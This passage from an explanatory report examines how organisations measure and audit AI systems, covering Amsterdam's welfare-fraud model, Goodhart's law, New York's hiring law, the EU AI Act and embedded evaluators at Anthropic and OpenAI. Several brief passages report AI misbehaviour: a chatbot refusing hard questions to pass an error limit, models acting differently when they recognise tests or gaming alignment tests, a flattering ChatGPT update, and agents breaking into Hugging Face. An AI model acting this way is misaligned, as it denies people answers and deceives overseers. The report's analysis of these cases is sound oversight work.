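Human review is another common reply, but the evidence from Amsterdam is discouraging. After the pilot, the city returned to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, city officials write that a second person checks every decision. This should catch careless mistakes, but two people with the same habits may overlook the same bias. The officials also report 301 complaints over three years about how staff treated people. They didn't sort these by type, and since 2020 they had recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the subject description. That number is nearly useless as a measure of discrimination, because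 people don't complain about bias they are unable to see.

### When a metric becomes a target

A valid metric may stop being valid once people try to improve their scores on it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now call this Goodhart's law.

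After the drift in its questions, the benefits office's chatbot got 2.2% of answers wrong, which is over the 2% limit. Housing made up 40% of the questions, childcare 30% and disability 30%, with error rates of 1%, 2% and 4%. Suppose an engineer then makes it respond to the harder half of the disability questions with "please call an adviser". Even if the remaining disability answers are no better than before, the error rate becomes

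0.40 × 1% + 0.30 × 2% + 0.15 × 4% = 1.6%

The chatbot passes, but 15% of the people who ask it a question get no answer. The engineer may have acted honestly, because sending people to an adviser is sometimes right. The metric was a reasonable guide to the quality of advice as long as nobody used refusals to lower it.

A target can mislead even if nobody changes the chatbot's behaviour to suit it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each of which gets 3% of answers wrong, and tests each one on a different sample of 500 answers. Any one version has about a 12% chance of getting 2% or fewer wrong by luck, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If one does, the team will pick it, and its dashboard will show an improvement that doesn't exist.

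Testing the chosen version again on fresh answers mostly solves this problem, because a version that won by luck is unlikely to be lucky twice. This is the argument for hidden and refreshed tests, and the statistics behind it are solid when the problem is luck. The evidence is more mixed for tests that researchers have reused for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a popular image recognition benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the models that did better on the old images still did better on the new ones, and the researchers concluded that years of reuse probably hadn't caused the drop. Fresh tests are therefore useful even when nobody has gamed the old ones.

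Hidden tests don't help much with the refusals, since a chatbot that avoids hard questions will avoid the new ones too. The office needs a second metric for refusals, such as the share of answerable questions that the chatbot answers. Hidden tests can also fail because models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found.

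Strathern's version of the law is too strong. Meta's coverage targets had loopholes, but an independent test found that delivery did become more even under the housing label. By contrast, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train ChatGPT and to judge the result, and the resulting update flattered people. One difference is that evening out an audience is close to what the settlement was meant to achieve, whereas a user's approval is only loosely related to good advice. A target probably does more damage when it is easy to improve the number without improving what it stands for.

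### Choosing a flattering metric, and trusting a chart too much

Someone who wants a good result may be able to get one by choosing which figures to publish, without changing the system. The city and Lighthouse Reports had data on Smart Check for eight demographic characteristics, so the four measures of fairness above would give 32 comparisons. A dishonest official could have published only the share of wrong flags among Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and used those accurate figures to announce that the original model favoured foreigners.

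Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that some practitioners chose whichever fairness metric made their model look good, which Amsterdam did not do. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, they gave 30 machine learning practitioners a model to develop and analysed how they went about it. Fairness toolkits could improve practice as well as harm it. The study is small and doesn't show how common it is for practitioners in companies to choose metrics this way.

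Using several metrics helps less here than it did for benchmarks, because a longer list gives a team more chances to find a favorable result. It works better if the team has to publish every result, or if it picks a metric and gives its reasons before it sees the results. Amsterdam explained its choice and kept to it when the pilot went badly. Meta's settlement fixed the formula in advance, and an outside firm recalculated the results. Both cases suggest that commitment helps, although nobody can know what would have happened without it.

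Honest people can also misread the results. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use tools that chart how a model makes its predictions, and surveyed another 197. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One of the two tools uses the same type of model that Amsterdam chose because it was easy to explain. There is no evidence that the city's staff misread their charts, but the study is a reason to doubt that people will understand a model just because it is considered explainable. Managers and council members would probably find the charts harder to understand than the data scientists did.

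This weakens the argument for human review as a safeguard against bad metrics, since the reviewer often works from the same dashboard. Reading some of the underlying cases is slower, but it gives the reviewer information that doesn't depend on the dashboard.

### Checking as a ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread through British public life, from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't inspect all the work themselves, so they often examined whether an organisation had a system for checking its own work. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Power argued that this could become a ritual that reassured everyone but revealed little about the quality of the work, and could also divert people from their work to whatever left a record.

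The same could easily happen to continuous evaluation. If a release requires a signed report, teams will produce one, even if the evaluation behind it is poor. A responsible AI team that has to show its value can count the evaluations it has run, but that number will rise whether or not anyone reads the results.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide, and describes further reviews. The outside bodies and consultants the city asked, except the Participation Council, had approved the project. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit".

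But the case also counts against Power's argument, because the pilot was a check with consequences. When it failed, the city gave up a project it had worked on for years. A useful way to tell a working check from a ritual is to ask what it has stopped or changed. By that standard, the pilot did far better than the earlier approvals, none of which had stopped the project.

The public record is closer to what Power described. The city last edited the register entry in September 2025, nearly two years after Groot Wassink ended the pilot. The entry lists the system as "out of use" but still states that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than a staff member at assessing which applications to investigate. It omits the pilot's results, which contradicted the claim about staff and cast serious doubt on the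 claim about equal treatment.

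## Who can make an organisation act on what it measures?

Amsterdam gave up Smart Check because one official had the power to stop it and had to answer to a city council. Many organisations that measure their AI systems have no such person. Pressure to act might instead come from a law, from procedures executives have set for themselves, or from outsiders a company has let in. In each case it matters who sees the results, who can stop a system, and what happens if nobody stops it.

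### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has covered software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions in New York City. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists three main duties. An employer must pay an independent auditor to test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the software.

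The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity using the disparate impact test from the loan example, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 22.5% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. The employer might still be sued under other discrimination laws, which gives it a reason not to publish a low ratio.

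Employers also have some choice over the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they can leave certain time periods out of an audit if they disclose the omission. Suppose the tool selected 12% of women in three months of the year and 26% in the other nine, with equal numbers of applicants each month and 30% of men selected throughout. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.75 for the whole year, but 0.87 without those three months. The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

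In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's rating 40% and work experience 20% could argue that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which a missing report could mean that an employer is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or uses no such tool.

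Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have selected people from different groups at similar rates, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Publication can't put much pressure on employers that can choose not to publish.

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for one violation that lasts a year. Fines that large would worry most employers if they expected to be caught. In December 2025, however, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement, which it called "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of these might not hold up as violations, but the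 difference is too large to be explained by strictness alone. The agency hadn't consulted the city's technology office.

Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Applicants also can't complain about software they don't know about, so even a perfect hotline would have missed many cases. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). DLA Piper reports that the agency has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

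The required test is itself part of the problem. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits made under the law and built software to automate the process. They found problems with the data's reliability, the demographic groups covered and the impact ratio as a metric. Both work for a company that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in more demanding audits, but they also know what the work involves.

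### The EU's duty to keep monitoring

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act (2024), the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Many systems that employers use in hiring, or that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, are high-risk, so a model like Smart Check would probably count. The provider has to write a monitoring plan in advance, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

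The Act also deals with part of the supplier problem. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor how it performs and inform the provider about risks. This duty would help in a case like the hospital dictation app if the app counted as high-risk, but it wouldn't guarantee that the supplier collected the right data. Article 72 doesn't specify which metrics to use or how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

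A provider that discovers its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider does nothing, national authorities can order it to act or restrict the system themselves. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. As written, these rules are far stronger than Local Law 144 because they let a regulator take a product off the market.

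There is little evidence yet on how well Article 72 of the EU AI Act works, because the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 72 exists to check compliance with these requirements, so it will have little practical force until they apply.

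### US state laws on frontier developers

Several US states have chosen to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

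Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of these laws requires developers to get a state's approval before releasing a model. They rely mainly on publicity, fines and reports after something has gone wrong. Whistleblower protection could still matter a lot inside a company. Ethics staff, for example, often lack the authority to stop a release, but the protection gives them a safer way to tell someone outside.

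SB 53 turns a developer's own framework into a legal obligation, which gives the developer a reason to write a less demanding one. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of doing this. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the charge in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk and added a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, because a company can't foresee every situation in which it might need to depart from its policy. But a policy that a company can change freely won't restrain it much when following the policy becomes expensive.

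### Safety cases and the power to stop inside a company

Executives can stop a system faster than any regulator. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI now tries to organise such decisions. Its teams prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release.

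To make a safety case, the benefits office would have to do more than meet the 2% limit in its release gate. It would also have to explain why the test questions resemble real ones, why the model judge is reliable enough, and what happens to claimants who still get a wrong answer. Reviewers can challenge any step of the argument, which makes it harder for the office to pass by choosing a convenient metric. This depends on reviewers having the time to find the weak steps and the authority to reject the argument.

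The review before staff use is a sensible addition, since a model can do damage before its public release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught incidents like this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

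OpenAI has shown it will sometimes pause work on its models. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable ones from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports that a central system can now halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay will probably come from deciding whether to give the order. The people who decide still work for the company that wants the model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often reviewers have rejected a safety case, or whether a launch date influenced their decision.

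Anthropic's record is mixed too. Calvin also criticised the third version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for dropping Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. In reply, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money, including adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse, delaying a model and supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. These decisions are evidence that a company can act against its immediate commercial interest, but they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic will do next time, because it was free to decide otherwise in each case.

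### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has checked several of Anthropic's risk reports. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

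METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. From the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. An outsider had found faults in the measurement that the company had missed, although correcting them wouldn't have changed the conclusion.

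The next review, published in October, dealt with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

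A low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not necessarily stay low, since each new model is usually more capable than the last. The conclusion might have carried over to the next model if safeguards had been the main reason the risk was low. Instead, someone has to repeat the assessment for each model, and Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it didn't use it or redact anything.

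METR had much more access for its next assessment. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this opinion but could not make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

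Readers also have less evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion. Closer access seems to have made METR better informed but its published reasoning harder to check.

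None of these reviews stopped a model. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, so the reviews don't show what Anthropic would do if an assessor concluded that the risk was high.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow their assessors to do

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements, using the terms the assessors have published where possible.

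| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks | Limited to agreed areas, for six people over four months |
| What the company can have removed | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
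| What the assessor can disclose about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended significantly on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions | How they affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce's staff will study OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, and will be able to read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if some of the worst risks arise before release. The full, unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's management and has some authority over the company.

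Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to check whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need records or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. The rule could prevent errors and gossip, but a reluctant company could also use it to withhold awkward facts, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

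These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A year later, assessors have much more control over their reports and can tell readers about the limits on their work.

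But the new terms fall short of the pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September 2026 to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that, and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers told NPR the programme falls far short. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible and thinks the company chose good assessors, but sees the omission of Altman's pledge as a sign of retreat. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

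Funding is another difficulty. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm with that much at stake has a reason to keep its client happy. Meta also paid the firm that checked its housing advertisements, but the government had to approve the choice of firm and could take disputes to court.

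In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. This is a good objection to the comparison, though Gyges's conclusion seems too strong. METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic, and a company that expelled its assessor after a bad review would have to explain that to customers and regulators.

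### Should measurement be voluntary or compulsory?

Companies can change a voluntary programme quickly. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026 and had METR inside the company by mid-October. By contrast, New York City passed its hiring law in 2021, began applying it in 2023, and was still struggling to enforce it in 2025. After a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*), and neither had to wait for a regulator to finish an investigation.

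Voluntary work can also go into more technical detail. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if criminals retrained it. OpenAI reports that outside reviewers' advice changed how it ran those tests, and that it published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. A legislature would have struggled to write such a test into law. The impact ratio in Local Law 144 is easy to specify, but it doesn't measure whether a hiring tool picks good candidates or treats disabled applicants fairly.

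There is less evidence on cost. A uniform audit could burden a small employer but would be a minor expense for a large one, so a voluntary system lets each organisation spend on the tests it considers most useful. New York's revenue threshold partly addresses the burden on small organisations by exempting smaller AI developers. Embedded evaluation seems expensive, judging by the sums that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest, and few companies that use AI could afford anything similar.

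Cotra raises a problem for both approaches. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI might escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could verify. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Huo (2026) reports similar doubts about the science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If Illinois's auditors have no better standard in 2028 than each developer's own framework, a company with a weak framework may pass easily. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can work out good standards. The redactions in METR's November assessment make that work harder.

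The best argument for compelling companies to act is that they can withdraw what they volunteer. Google dropped its commitments on weapons and surveillance, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, and OpenAI has so far given its assessors less access than Altman pledged. In the small test described earlier, Meta's system worked much better under the housing label, where a court could enforce targets, than under the job and credit labels.

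New York City's Local Law 144 shows that compulsory rules can fail too. It let employers judge whether it applied to them, set no minimum result, and depended on an agency that found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. Meta's settlement defined the metric, set targets, gave a reviewer access to data and named a court to settle disputes. These differences probably matter more than whether a rule is compulsory in name, although two cases can't show which difference matters most.

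A law could also let specialists choose the tests and set only the terms of their work. It might guarantee assessors access, stop a company from dismissing them over an unwelcome finding, and require them to send their full report to a regulator that can halt a release. Assessors could then change their tests as models change, which a statute with a fixed formula doesn't allow. This would be closer to the bank supervision that Amodei had in mind. The regulator would need enough expertise to understand the reports, and New York City's agency lacked that expertise even for a law based on simple ratios.
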